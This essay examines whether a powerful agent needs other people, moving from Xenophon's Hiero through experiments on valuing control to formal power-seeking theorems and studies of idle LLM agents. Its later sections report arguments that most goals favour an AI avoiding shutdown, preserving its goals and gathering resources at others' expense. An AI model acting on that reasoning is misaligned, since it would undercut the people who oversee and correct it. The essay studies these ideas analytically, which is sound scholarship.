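Hiero says he can't kill all his enemies because they include everyone he rules, and he would have no subjects left. This protects the population as a whole but hardly anyone in particular. If a tyrant needs ten thousand subjects and has a million, he can kill any one of them, or most of them, and still have enough. He does have some reason to care how the rest are doing, and Hiero admits that a tyrant has to be something of a patriot because he can't be safe or prosperous without his city. But Hiero also says that good harvests don't please him, because he expects people to be humbler when they are poorer. He needs his subjects but, like Thrasymachus's shepherd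 with his flock, doesn't keep them for their own sake.

A ruler who needs victims has a reason to harm people. Hiero wants Dailochus's favours only if Dailochus gives them willingly, but he says that if Dailochus were his enemy, it would be an exquisite pleasure to take something from him by force. That pleasure depends on the victim minding the loss, so kindness would spoil it. A sadist's power is likewise useless to him without other people, which gives him a reason to keep them alive so that he can hurt them, and they would be much safer if he could enjoy himself without them.

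To show that an agent that needs people will benefit them, we have to find something it wants and can get only by making their lives go better. Freely given affection is the best candidate in the *Hiero*, because frightened people can't be relied on to give it. But a ruler can earn sincere gratitude without leaving anyone better off. If he secretly neglects the dykes and then sends boats when the river floods, the families he rescues will be truly grateful, even though they have lost their homes. As long as they don't find out about the dykes, he has everything that Simonides promised Hiero.

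## Experiments on why people value power and effort

Strauss and Kojève relied on old texts, but economists have tried to find out what ordinary people want by letting them pay for it in experiments. If someone gives up real money for control that earns her nothing, she presumably wants control for some other reason. These experiments test the premise about use only as a claim about motives.

### Subtracting what control earns

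Control usually benefits the people who have it, so it is hard to tell whether they also value it for its own sake. A manager who won't delegate may love being in charge, or she may just expect her staff to do the work badly. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to measure how much people value control apart from what they expect to earn from it. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, explain the method and repeat the experiment.

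One player, the boss, starts with control and can hand it to another player, the deputy. Whoever ends up in control picks one of two projects and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Both players write down their choices before they know who will be in control. The boss also states the minimum effort the deputy must have chosen for her to hand over control. She doesn't know what effort he chose, so her best strategy is to state the effort at which she would be equally happy with either of them in control.

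Suppose the boss chooses an effort of 50 and says she will hand over control if the deputy's effort is at least 40. If she keeps control, she has an even chance of ending up with 195 or 75 points after points are deducted for her effort. If the deputy takes over with an effort of exactly 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and otherwise gets 100. Her minimum of 40 shows that keeping control with the first gamble is just as good, for her, as giving up control with the second.

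Later in the session, the boss sees both gambles again as ordinary lotteries, without being told where they came from. She states the smallest sum she would accept in place of each. If she says 140 for the gamble that came with control and 160 for the one that came without it, control itself must have been worth 20 points to her. Each lottery also pays another participant what the deputy would have earned, so her feelings about risk and other people's earnings affect both amounts and can't explain the difference.

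In experiments by Bartling and colleagues, Swiss subjects valued control at 27 points on average, in games where a successful project paid the boss between 140 and 560 points. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) report in *Decision Rights* that these subjects valued control more when the stakes were higher and when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. The second result is surprising if people keep control to protect themselves, since a boss has least to fear from a deputy who wants the same things.

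Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say which motive explained the 27 points. Keeping control lets a boss decide what her deputy earns and stops him from deciding what she earns, and she might have wanted either.

### Control with nobody else in the game

To separate these motives, Ferreira and colleagues varied the deputy. Some bosses faced a human deputy, as before. Others faced a computer program that always chose the project a self-interested deputy would choose and picked its effort at random. A third group faced the same program acting on behalf of a person who had no say in its choices but received whatever the deputy would have earned.

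A boss who pays for control when she faces only the program must want something that doesn't involve another player. Ferreira and colleagues call this self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. If she pays more when her decision affects a passive person, the extra is the value she puts on power over that person. If she pays still more when the human deputy makes his own choices, the additional amount is the value she puts on not being subject to someone else's decisions.

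The analysis covered 274 bosses, all students, at two universities in France and two in Japan. Self-reliance was worth about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Power over another person added about 6 points in France, which could be due to chance. In Japan it subtracted about 9, which is weak evidence that the bosses there slightly disliked it. Independence from another person's decisions added nothing in France and, if anything, was unwelcome in Japan. Overall, 89% of the bosses valued control positively, and the Japanese bosses valued it about twice as highly when playing against a machine as when playing against a person.

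This counts against the view that people want control only because of what it lets them do to others or stops others from doing to them. But the groups were small, with roughly 40 to 60 bosses for each type of deputy in each country, so the experiment could have missed a modest taste for power. The result is also about power-to, in particular the ability to decide how one's own project goes, and nobody doubted that a person with no one else around might value that ability.

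### Keeping other people out

Neri and Rommeswinkel came to a different conclusion from a card game with 244 students in Cologne. One player in each pair bids for the right to choose a card. If she wins, she sees which of two cards pays her more and takes it, so she is certain of the higher payment. If she loses, her partner chooses a card from another box for his own benefit, and she has an even chance of the higher or the lower payment. The experimenters later asked her to choose between sure sums and coin tosses with similar prizes, and used her choices to calculate how much she should have bid if she cared only about money and risk.

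People bid more than that, by about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payments. In half of the rounds, the winner's choice also affected what her partner earned. Bids were no higher in those rounds, where winning brought power over the partner.

One group played a version in which the winner had no choice. Her box contained a single card, which always paid her the higher amount. People overbid by about as much in this version, though they should have overbid by less if they had been bidding for the freedom to choose. Winning still meant that her partner no longer determined her payment, and Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people were paying for this. They call the motive interference aversion. It best explained the bids of 77% of the people in the version without a choice, but there were only 22 of them.

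Cologne students apparently paid to keep other people out of their affairs, while French and Japanese students paid just as readily to keep out a machine. The timing of their decisions may partly explain the difference. Ferreira's bosses had already chosen a project and an effort before learning who would be in charge, so losing control meant seeing their own plan thrown away. Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders bid before seeing their cards, so they had no plan to lose. Ferreira and colleagues similarly suggest that wanting to see one's decision carried out may crowd out the wish for independence.

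Another difference is that nobody in Cologne bid against a computer. Neri and Rommeswinkel inferred the dislike of interference by comparing the card game with the questions about coin tosses, and they admit that it may include the effect of anything else that differed between the two. An experiment by Butler and Miller that they describe offers some outside support, because people in it wanted more compensation for relying on someone who acted with full knowledge and intent than for relying on a randomising device.

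A dislike of interference gives little support to step 4 of the four-step argument, which says that a dominant agent has reason to keep others in existence and benefit them. If power were attractive because it prevents interference from others, an agent would be best off alone in this respect, and a dominant agent would have some reason to make everyone else powerless or get rid of them. The desire for self-reliance is less threatening, since a person can carry out her own plans with others around, but it doesn't give her a reason to want them there.

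### Choosing what a stranger earns

Neither experiment gave people much chance to enjoy power-over. The winner of the Cologne card game didn't know which card her partner would prefer, so she could take little pleasure in choosing for her partner, whether she wanted to be kind or cruel.

Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, tested whether people value direct power over someone else's earnings. Two players each start with $12.30. The active player can leave things as they are, or pay up to $2 for the right to set the other player's earnings anywhere between nothing and $16.30. Her own earnings don't depend on the amount she picks, so paying gets her only the power to choose.

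She might pay out of generosity, because she wants the other player to have $16.30. Pikulina and Tergiman check for this in a later part of the experiment. If she paid a dollar and gave the other player $16.30, she now chooses between those same two payments and the original $12.30 each. Generosity should lead her to give up the dollar again, so if she keeps it, she must have been paying to choose the other player's payment herself.

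About 28% of the subjects valued power but showed no concern for what the other player received. They gave up more than 10% of their potential earnings to set the other player's pay, but then wouldn't give up anything for the payments they had chosen. Including people who cared about both the power and the result, about 36% valued power. About 47% cared only about their own money.

Pikulina and Tergiman then varied what players could buy. In one version, paying made a computer pick the other player's earnings at random, and hardly anyone wanted this kind of power. This helps explain why the other two experiments found so little desire for power, because a boss in Ferreira's game could raise or lower someone's chances but couldn't decide what that person earned.

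In another version, the money went to a charity instead of another player. The choices were the same, but almost no one would pay purely for power. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that others matter to the enjoyment of power. It also suggests that they don't matter as beneficiaries, because a charity can usually do more good with an extra $4 than a student can. The people who paid for power seem to have wanted control over a particular person's earnings.

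Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, tested this on a much larger and more varied group, 1,800 people recruited online in the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal. They find a choice whose outcome the participant doesn't care about and see whether she will still pay to make it. She first decides how to divide points between two strangers. One option gives each stranger 2,000 points, while the second gives one stranger 3,000 and the other a smaller amount, which the experimenters adjust until she finds the two options equally good. She then faces the same two options for two new strangers, and can either pay to make the choice herself or leave it to somebody else.

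For each of 1,514 people, the experimenters found a pair of options that seemed equally good to that person. If the options really are equally good to her, it can't matter to her which one the other person would pick. Still, 41.4% paid to do the choosing, giving up an average of 8.2% of the money they had been given. Another 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and the remaining 18.8% gave up money to avoid having to choose.

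Some participants might have paid only to get the option they slightly preferred. The experimenters used ten rounds of questions to reduce this possibility, and 8.2% is a lot to pay for a slight preference. A slight preference is also unlikely to explain why nearly a fifth of people paid to hand the choice over. These people may have disliked being responsible for which stranger did badly. Power was a burden to them even though it was private and required no effort, so a claim about what power is worth "to its holder" has to allow for people who would rather not have it.

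People seem to want control over their own decisions more than control over other people's. Neri and Rommeswinkel summarise a 2016 experiment in which Ertac and colleagues found that subjects would pay to make their own decisions and would also pay, but less, to make someone else's.

### Power that changes nothing

The experiment in *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), a University of Arizona working paper, removes more of the uses of power than the others do. The game resembles Pikulina and Tergiman's, except that the buyer decides how much power to buy. The more she spends, up to $2, the further she can move her partner's earnings from $12.30. In some rounds she can only raise them, in others only lower them, and in others do either.

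Buyers often paid for a wider range than they used. Someone might buy the ability to raise her partner's earnings by $4 and then raise them by only $2, which she could have done for half the price. The extra power wasn't a precaution, because she set her partner's earnings almost immediately after paying and learned nothing in between. Unless she was careless or changed her mind, she liked having options she didn't intend to use.

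Gidseg also ran the game with points in place of money. The points bought nothing, and the partner only saw them next to his earnings at the end. Many people paid as much for power over points as for power over money. This counts against the premise about use, at least as a claim about motives, because they paid real money for power that left nobody better or worse off.

The points in Gidseg's experiment did belong to someone, though. The most interesting version for the dependence claim would have people pay to change a number that belongs to nobody, but the experiment doesn't include one. If people paid just as much, their motive would apparently be the pleasure of affecting something, or relief from boredom, and a lone agent could have either. If they stopped paying, they would have needed another person, although not one whom the power could benefit. In the charity version of Pikulina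 and Tergiman's game, subjects lost interest when there was no fellow player to affect, which makes the second outcome a little more likely.

If the second outcome is right, these people want power over others for its own sake, but only on the condition that someone else is there, even if that person is just a name and a row of digits. Korsgaard's example of the enamelled frying pan has the same structure. The dependence claim is then true of what these people want, but that implies nothing about helping the other person.

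### Whether anyone has to know

Gidseg found that people behaved the same however much their partners knew about their power. Some partners learned only that another player had influenced their earnings, while others saw the instructions the powerful player had received and the choice she had made. A third group of players didn't know whether their own decision or their partner's would count, and this didn't affect their behaviour either. We might have expected people to pay more for power that others know about, since Hiero's subjects flattered him and Hegel's master wanted acknowledgement.

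The subjects in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment never found out whose decision had counted, and Gomez-Martinez and Herz's subjects chose in private. Many of them still paid for power. Evidently a person can enjoy power without anyone seeing it, and even without being sure she had any.

Rulers may still care about recognition. A stranger who reads on a screen that you gave him $14 learns what you did, but he doesn't show you deference, as people do when they stand for a ruler entering the room. Ferreira and colleagues similarly say that power may still be valuable for the status and recognition it brings, which their experiment deliberately leaves out.

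People may also prefer that others not know about their power. Gidseg describes an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which one person divides $10 with another and is then allowed to back out. Anyone who backs out receives $9, and the other person gets nothing and never learns there was money to divide. People who backed out could have had more by staying and keeping the whole $10. Far fewer people backed out when the other person would never learn about the money anyway. Some people, then, will give up a dollar so that the other person doesn't find out they had power and didn't use it kindly. A dominant agent with the same sense of shame might treat people better because they were watching, or it might keep them from finding out that it could have helped them.

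### What the others get out of it

The experimenters recorded what people did with the power they bought, so we can check whether people who want power over others also want to do them good. In Pikulina and Tergiman's game, nearly 94% of those who cared about the other player's earnings always gave that player the maximum. Those who wanted only the power gave amounts across almost the whole range, and the same person might be generous in one round and stingy in the next.

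Gidseg sorts people by what they did across all the rounds. About 28% were benevolent, meaning that they never lowered their partner's earnings when they bought power. Another 10% were malevolent, meaning that they never raised their partner's earnings. The largest group, 37%, were capricious and sometimes raised their partner's earnings and sometimes lowered them. The remaining 24% bought power at most once.

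The malevolent were the smallest group, and even the capricious left their partners slightly better off on average. But the benevolent paid as much for power over worthless points as for power over money, so they seem to have wanted power for itself rather than to help their partners. The malevolent cared more about what their power did to others. Those who had played for money first bought much less power when they could only take away points.

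Gidseg suggests that the best person to put in charge might be someone who doesn't want the job. People who bought power only once always used it to raise their partner's earnings, and by more than any other group did.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that the more people would pay for power over strangers, the less weight they gave to equality and the more they gave to the total amount handed out. People who would pay more were also more inclined to agree that rule by a strong leader or the army is a good way to govern a country, and they scored higher on a questionnaire about whether some groups should dominate others. These are correlations, and preferring a larger total isn't cruelty, because it can mean giving up an equal split so that there is more to share. But the results don't support the hope that people who value power for itself will also care about those they rule.

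In all these games, the player who values power needs the other player to exist but not to do well. This matches the half of step 4 about keeping others in existence. One partner was enough for Gidseg's buyers.

### Choosing and trying

Effort in these games is only a number that reduces a player's points, so we can't learn much from them about why people work. Sjöström and colleagues came closer to that question in an experiment that Neri and Rommeswinkel discuss. People either had or lacked the right to choose their project from a menu, and no other player's decisions affected them. Those with the right to choose put in more effort. This fits a dislike of regret, perhaps because a project's failure is more painful when you picked it yourself.

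If so, at least one source of effort doesn't depend on a beneficiary or an audience. A castaway who chooses to build a raft rather than a hut can work harder because the raft was his idea. Kojève's example of a child making sand pies on an empty beach is plausible for the same reason. But trying harder at a project one has chosen is different from continuing with one that is no use to anyone, oneself included. To find out whether effort needs a beneficiary, an experimenter would have to keep the task and the choice the same and change only whether the work helped somebody.

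Falk and Kosfeld, whose work Ferreira and colleagues cite, found in 2006 that people may do less for a boss who controls them. A ruler who depends on her subjects' work therefore has a reason to leave them some freedom, at least until machines can do that work.

### What a price can show

A price measures how much someone wants a thing. People pay for cigarettes, and some would pay for revenge, but that doesn't make either worth having. Gidseg's buyers may likewise have wasted their money on power over a stranger's worthless points. The experiments also can't show that a thing has no value because people won't pay for it. If nobody in Cologne paid extra for the freedom to choose a card, they may have found choosing a card too dull to pay for.

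Surveys that ask people to judge from outside come a little closer to the question of value, because respondents have nothing to gain. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as spectators. An overwhelming majority treated freedom as valuable in itself, and most of them also judged how free someone was by how many options he had. These spectators would probably rather be the hermit than the prisoner in solitary confinement. However, the survey measures opinions, and all the respondents grew up among people who could take options away.

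The students in Rennes and Osaka who played against a computer were the closest to lone agents in these experiments, but they were still not very close. A researcher had invited them, and they expected to go home afterwards. The experimenters could remove the other players from the game, but the price of control was still in points that the students could exchange for euros or yen, and money has value only because other people accept it.

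The student's liking for doing things herself has a history too. She belongs to a species that lives in groups, and other people have sometimes helped her and sometimes let her down. People may enjoy carrying out their own plans partly because relying on others is risky. If so, the enjoyment could persist in someone who is alone, as hunger persists in someone who has no food. But a mind without such a past might have far more power than the student and not care whether it makes the decisions.

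## Formal models, and AI agents with no one to serve

Even when an economist removes the other players from a game, the remaining player is still shaped by their upbringing. A formal model avoids this problem because its agent has no past except what the modeller writes down. The modeller states a goal and a situation, then works out the best way to pursue the goal. The answer applies to anything that fits the description, whether a castaway or a computer program.

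### Power with nobody else in the model

The usual model of choices over time is the Markov decision process. It lists the situations the agent could be in, called states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a score, and a discount rate sets how much less later scores count than earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy gives the highest total score.

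None of this mentions another agent. If there are other people, what they do is part of what might happen next, like the weather.

Suppose a castaway reaches a fork. The left path leads down to a cove that he can never leave. The right path leads up to a plateau, from which he can go down to any one of three other coves, but he can never leave the one he picks. We don't know what he likes in a cove, so we give each one a random score, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cove on the left is worth 1/2 on average. On the right he can choose the best of three, which averages 3/4. In general, the best of n scores averages n/(n+1), so a fourth cove would add less than the third did.

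*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in much the same way, as the score the agent could earn from now on with an optimal policy, averaged over many possible goals. The definition leaves out the score of the agent's present state, which the agent can no longer change, and rescales the total so that a long future doesn't make it infinite. It measures power-to and is close to Hobbes's definition in *Leviathan*.

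Measuring power by the optimal policy can exaggerate what an agent can do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which ticket it is. They offer a second version that counts only the policies the agent knows about. Suppose five coves are within reach. A castaway who wanders at random gets 1/2 on average, one who knows the way to three of them gets 3/4, and one who knows the way to all five gets 5/6. Learning the paths makes him more powerful, although nothing on the island has changed and nobody else is there.

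### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues prove that, in many situations, more goals favour the choice that leaves more possibilities open. For example, any four different scores can be assigned to the four coves in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. The highest score is in one of the three coves on the right in 18 of them, so three quarters of these goals make it best to go right.

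Their main theorem generalises this. It concerns a very patient agent, which cares only about its average score in the long run and therefore only about where it ends up. If one set of places to end up contains a copy of another set, then the larger set is favoured by at least as many of the reshuffled goals as the smaller. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one final state, "game over", while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore best for most goals, even those unrelated to the game's usual score. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that its owners can switch off.

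The theorem's result about most goals doesn't establish the same result for most agents. It counts every reshuffling of scores equally, but people who build AI systems usually try to pick a good goal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also covers only optimal policies in models with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to messier cases, but they haven't proved it.

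Even in a simple model, seeking power can waste time. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two routes, one to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The route to more power is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour. Similarly, a big railway junction gives a traveller more choices than a village station does, but going through it would take longer for someone who only wants to reach the village.

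### A castaway with two kinds of goal

So far a cove's score could stand for anything, including what happens to other people there. To test the dependence claim, we can split the score into two parts. An outcome is then worth *a* times a solitary good, such as warmth or an understanding of the tides, plus *b* times the welfare of others, where *a* is never negative. The two goods vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

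If nobody else exists, the second part is zero in every cove. One cove is then worth *a*/2 on average and the best of three is worth 3*a*/4, so the two extra coves are worth *a*/4. That is zero only when *a* is zero, so in this model the dependence claim is true only of an agent with no solitary goals. Even a slight curiosity about the tides makes the claim false, though the extra coves are then worth very little.

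The figure of *a*/4 assumes that the scores are spread evenly, but the conclusion holds without that assumption. An extra option can't lower the best score, and it raises the average best score whenever it has some chance of being the best.

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the agent cares only about other people's welfare. Alone, it gets nothing from one cove or from three. With other people there, one cove is worth 1/2 and three are worth 3/4, so the extra power is worth 1/4. This agent therefore has a reason to keep others in existence and to benefit them, which is the last step of the four-step argument. But it has that reason because we set *b* to 1.

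If we change *b* to −1, the agent wants other people to do badly. When others are present, one option is worth −1/2 to it on average. With three it can pick the one in which they fare worst, which is worth −1/4. Extra power is again worth 1/4, and again only when other people exist. Yet an empty world would give this agent a score of 0, which is better than either. The dependence claim is completely true of its power, and it would still rather be alone. (If welfare could fall below zero, the agent might prefer to keep people and make them miserable.)

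The model doesn't determine what *a* and *b* ought to be. Someone who thinks only the good of others is worth pursuing will set *a* to zero, which immediately implies the dependence claim, but someone who agrees with Aristotle about contemplation won't. The model also treats power purely as a means, so we can't use it to test whether power has final value.

### What foresight is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved a similar result about information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) states it as the claim that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Expected utility is the average of how good the possible outcomes are by the agent's own standards, weighted by their probabilities. The claim holds because the agent can always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway, so it can't expect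 to end up worse off.

Suppose the castaway has time to dig in only one of two places, and water is equally likely to be under either one, but not both. Finding water is worth 1 and finding none is worth 0. If he guesses, he can expect 1/2. If he could see underground, he would get 1, so perfect foresight is worth 1/2 to him. A hint that is right four times out of five would raise his expectation to 0.8, so it would be worth 0.3.

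Foresight is worth nothing if he can't act on it. If he has no bucket or shelter, knowing tomorrow's weather won't make him any drier or less thirsty. Information that looks useful is also worthless if it wouldn't change what he does. Suppose there is also a muddy stream worth a guaranteed 0.9. He would drink from the stream with or without the hint, because digging with the hint is worth only 0.8.

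As with the coves, we can multiply these figures by *a*. Foresight about the water is then worth *a*/2 to a lone agent, or nothing if the agent has no solitary goals.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out two assumptions behind such calculations. One is that knowledge has no final value. This excludes the mathematician who wants to understand a proof for its own sake, so the theorem can't show that her understanding is worthless. The other is that nobody else can see what the agent knows. A bank clerk may be safer if she doesn't know the combination to the safe and robbers know that she doesn't. The castaway has nobody around to learn what he knows, so the theorem fits him better than it fits the clerk.

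Other people can also make one's own intelligence less useful. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge, which takes time and effort to acquire. He compares such an agent to the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain. A castaway has no experts to ask, so his own intelligence is more useful to him.

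### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On this view, an agent could be brilliant and want only to calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is right, the argument can't be rescued by claiming that a very intelligent agent is bound to care about others, so that *b* grows with intelligence.

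Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that moral facts might motivate anyone who fully understood them. He replies that an agent could be excellent at predicting and planning but lack the ability to understand those facts.

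This reply works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis doesn't contradict someone who defines it as the ability to see what is worth doing, but they would have to say that the agent calculating pi is not intelligent, even if it can easily outwit them. The thesis is also only that such agents are possible, not that they are likely or that building one with a particular goal would be easy.

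Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful as means to so many final goals that we can expect intelligent agents to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent whose goal is to calculate pi won't keep calculating it if someone switches the agent off or changes its goal.

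People often accumulate wealth to impress each other, but Bostrom argues that an agent with no rivals would still have reason to gather vast resources. With good enough technology, matter and energy are useful for almost anything, and launching one probe that copies itself could be enough to collect them across much of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences and faster computers.

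Bostrom's most extreme example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. This complicates the idea that an agent with everything it needs has surplus power, because an agent that can never be quite certain of success always has some use for more. But each check brings less benefit than the one before, and Bostrom assumes that the agent has nothing better to do and that checking uses up nothing it cares about. If it cared even slightly about anything that checking used up, it would eventually stop.

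### Seeking power by default

Turner's theorem concerns agents that add up scores over time. Tarsney asks whether power is useful for most goals without assuming that agents work this way. His agents make a series of choices, with chance events in between, until they reach a final outcome. At any point, an agent can bring about some range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. An agent has more power when this range is wider.

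Tarsney then imagines an agent with randomly generated goals. No outcome is favored in advance, and the only goal he excludes is indifference, which would rate every outcome equally. If one situation offers all the lotteries that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the situation with the wider range. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. More money or energy might widen the range in this way.

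Tarsney excludes indifferent agents because they have, in effect, no goals. An agent for whom the dependence claim is true cares only about others, so when it is left alone it finds all outcomes equally good and becomes indifferent. Tarsney's result therefore agrees with the castaway's *a*/4. Power is useful to an agent that prefers some outcomes to others, and a lone agent can have such preferences as long as it has a goal that doesn't involve others.

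The result has a serious limit, because we often can't say which of two situations gives an agent more power. Suppose a canteen has three dishes, including liver and trifle. At one counter you rule out a dish and get one of the other two with equal probability. At another you pick a dish and get it with probability 3/5, while each of the others has probability 1/5. Someone who dislikes only the liver should go to the first counter, where she is sure to get something she likes, because her chance at the second is only 4/5. Someone who likes only the trifle should go to the second, where her chance is 3/5 instead of 1/2, so neither counter gives more power to everyone. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

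He thinks the prediction works better for agents with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such power leaves an agent no worse off whatever its goal, and better off under most goals. Where many agents compete, and seeking power is dangerous and means giving up a quiet life, the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what they will do.

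Tarsney was responding to two philosophers who doubt that power is useful for most goals in any interesting sense. Tarsney says Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but not that power is one of them. Gallow also objects that power is trivially useful if it means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. David Thorstad argued that the theorems about power, including Turner's, don't prove what they are meant to prove and give no strong support to worries about catastrophe. Tarsney describes both critics as finding a lack of support for the thesis, not as proving it false.

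Gallow's objection applies to the castaway too. The extra coves were worth *a*/4 to him partly because he gave up nothing to reach them. If *a* is 1 and the climb to the plateau lowers his payoff by 0.3, he should take the left path, unless he already knows that one of the coves on the right is much better. Tarsney admits that nearly every real choice closes off some options, but replies that the result still matters because an agent that values power will give something up or run some risk to get it. That seems right, but how much it will give up or risk depends on its goals, and we were trying to avoid assumptions about those.

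### When one agent's power reduces another's

An agent can want more power without wanting anyone else to have less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would accept any other toppings one of them suggested. By his definition, each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one could get what she wanted only if the others couldn't stop her.

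Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others. So do Turner and colleagues, although they conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Bostrom remarks that humans might threaten such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

A dominant agent doesn't need others to defer to it, because nobody can overrule its choices. If its position is secure, it gains nothing by weakening people further, but it might still want the land they live on. An agent with *b* equal to zero would give no weight to the fact that a field feeds a village.

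Turner and colleagues cite earlier research that varied a program's goal in games with a human player. The program behaves like an enemy when it tries to minimise the player's control over what happens, and helpfully when it tries to maximise that control. Both goals depend on the player, but the programmers' choices determine whether that is good for the player, as they do the sign of *b*.

### AI agents without a task

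Large language models learn from a lot of human writing to predict how a text continues. Developers turn them into agents by giving them tools and letting them act over many steps. Users normally give these agents a task, but a few researchers have run agents without one to see what they do.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for a total of 18 runs. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the note an agent wrote at the end of one cycle became its starting point for the next. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, but couldn't otherwise act on the outside world. Szeider told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted.

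Seven of the 18 agents set themselves projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven philosophised about their own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three of its runs. An o3 agent designed a new search algorithm based on the trails that ants leave, wrote a program to test it, and looked for bugs by reasoning through the code because it couldn't run the program. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself, and it called the wrong prediction a "fascinating result".

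No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This doesn't refute the theorems about power, which concern agents that pursue a fixed goal perfectly. The runs were also short and gave the agents little to acquire.

The agents weren't really alone, either. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator about eight messages per run, and the operator answered. When an Opus agent asked how to win the game they were playing, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent then wrote about how scarcity creates significance. The instructions also described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration", a strong hint about what to do.

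Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, ran a larger test on ten models, several of them small. They built folders of invented records for four public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing and a city dividing its budget. The records contained problems that an agent could have worked on, including gaps in the data and groups getting less than their share. In 1,800 runs the agents had only an open-ended instruction, such as "Do what you want."

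The agents looked at the records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% they wrote no file and carried on, often rereading the same files, until their turns or time ran out. Only 18.7% of the runs produced a piece of work or a task that the agent had set itself. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary file instead, 86.0% of runs produced something. Results differed widely between models. Google's Gemma 3 produced nothing in any open-ended run, while Apertus, a small open model, produced something in 90% of them. Most of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate.

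Kozachek and Srivastava compared these results with runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder, which comes close to testing whether agents do more when there is someone to help. They hardly did. Agents produced something in 16.0% of the runs in the nearly empty folder, compared with 18.7% in the earlier runs, and the difference could be due to chance. Across nine of the models, agents mentioned at least one of the problems in 72% of open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3%.

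However, the comparison is a poor test of motive. The residents and patients existed only in the files, so nothing an agent wrote could help them. The agents also could not ask anyone questions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs with records, they wrote that they needed an instruction, and emailing someone to request one might have been sensible in a real office.

In *OpenLife*, by contrast, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a budget, and running out of money counted as death. The researchers assigned them no task but designed them to keep themselves going, which is a kind of goal. One agent compiled its essays into a book and sold one copy for $5. None earned enough to survive, so the researchers started giving each agent $15 a day.

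At first the agents mostly replied to messages from people or each other. The software's default instructions described them as personal assistants with no independent goals. In late April the researchers deleted that description and told the agents they were artificial life, living in the real world. After that, the share of messages the agents sent unprompted rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues admit that they can't separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new description.

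### Imitation and motive

When an agent starts a project nobody asked for, we have little reason to prefer the explanation that it wants something to the explanation that it learned the behaviour from human writing. People with free time also start projects, keep diaries and wonder who they are, and they have written about it at length. A model that had learned to continue their writing would probably behave the same way whether or not it wanted anything. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did.

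Idleness is just as hard to interpret. An agent that rereads a file for fifty turns may have no motive to act without someone to serve, may have learned from its training as an assistant to wait for instructions, or may be bad at planning. Bostrom's theses don't help us choose between these explanations, because they concern agents with definite final goals, and nobody knows whether these agents have any.

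We can't settle the matter by asking the models either. Szeider had all six rate, from 1 to 10, how much conscious experience each of the 18 agents had. The same agent could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. GPT-5 gave its own runs a 1, while Gemini gave its own an average of 8.3.

The wording of the instructions affects an agent's behavior so much that an experimenter could get almost any result. An agent told that it is an explorer explores, and one told that it is alive starts more conversations. As with people, a better test would change only whether the work could help anyone. Even then, the agent would have learned from text written for readers, so it might write as if it had an audience when it had none.

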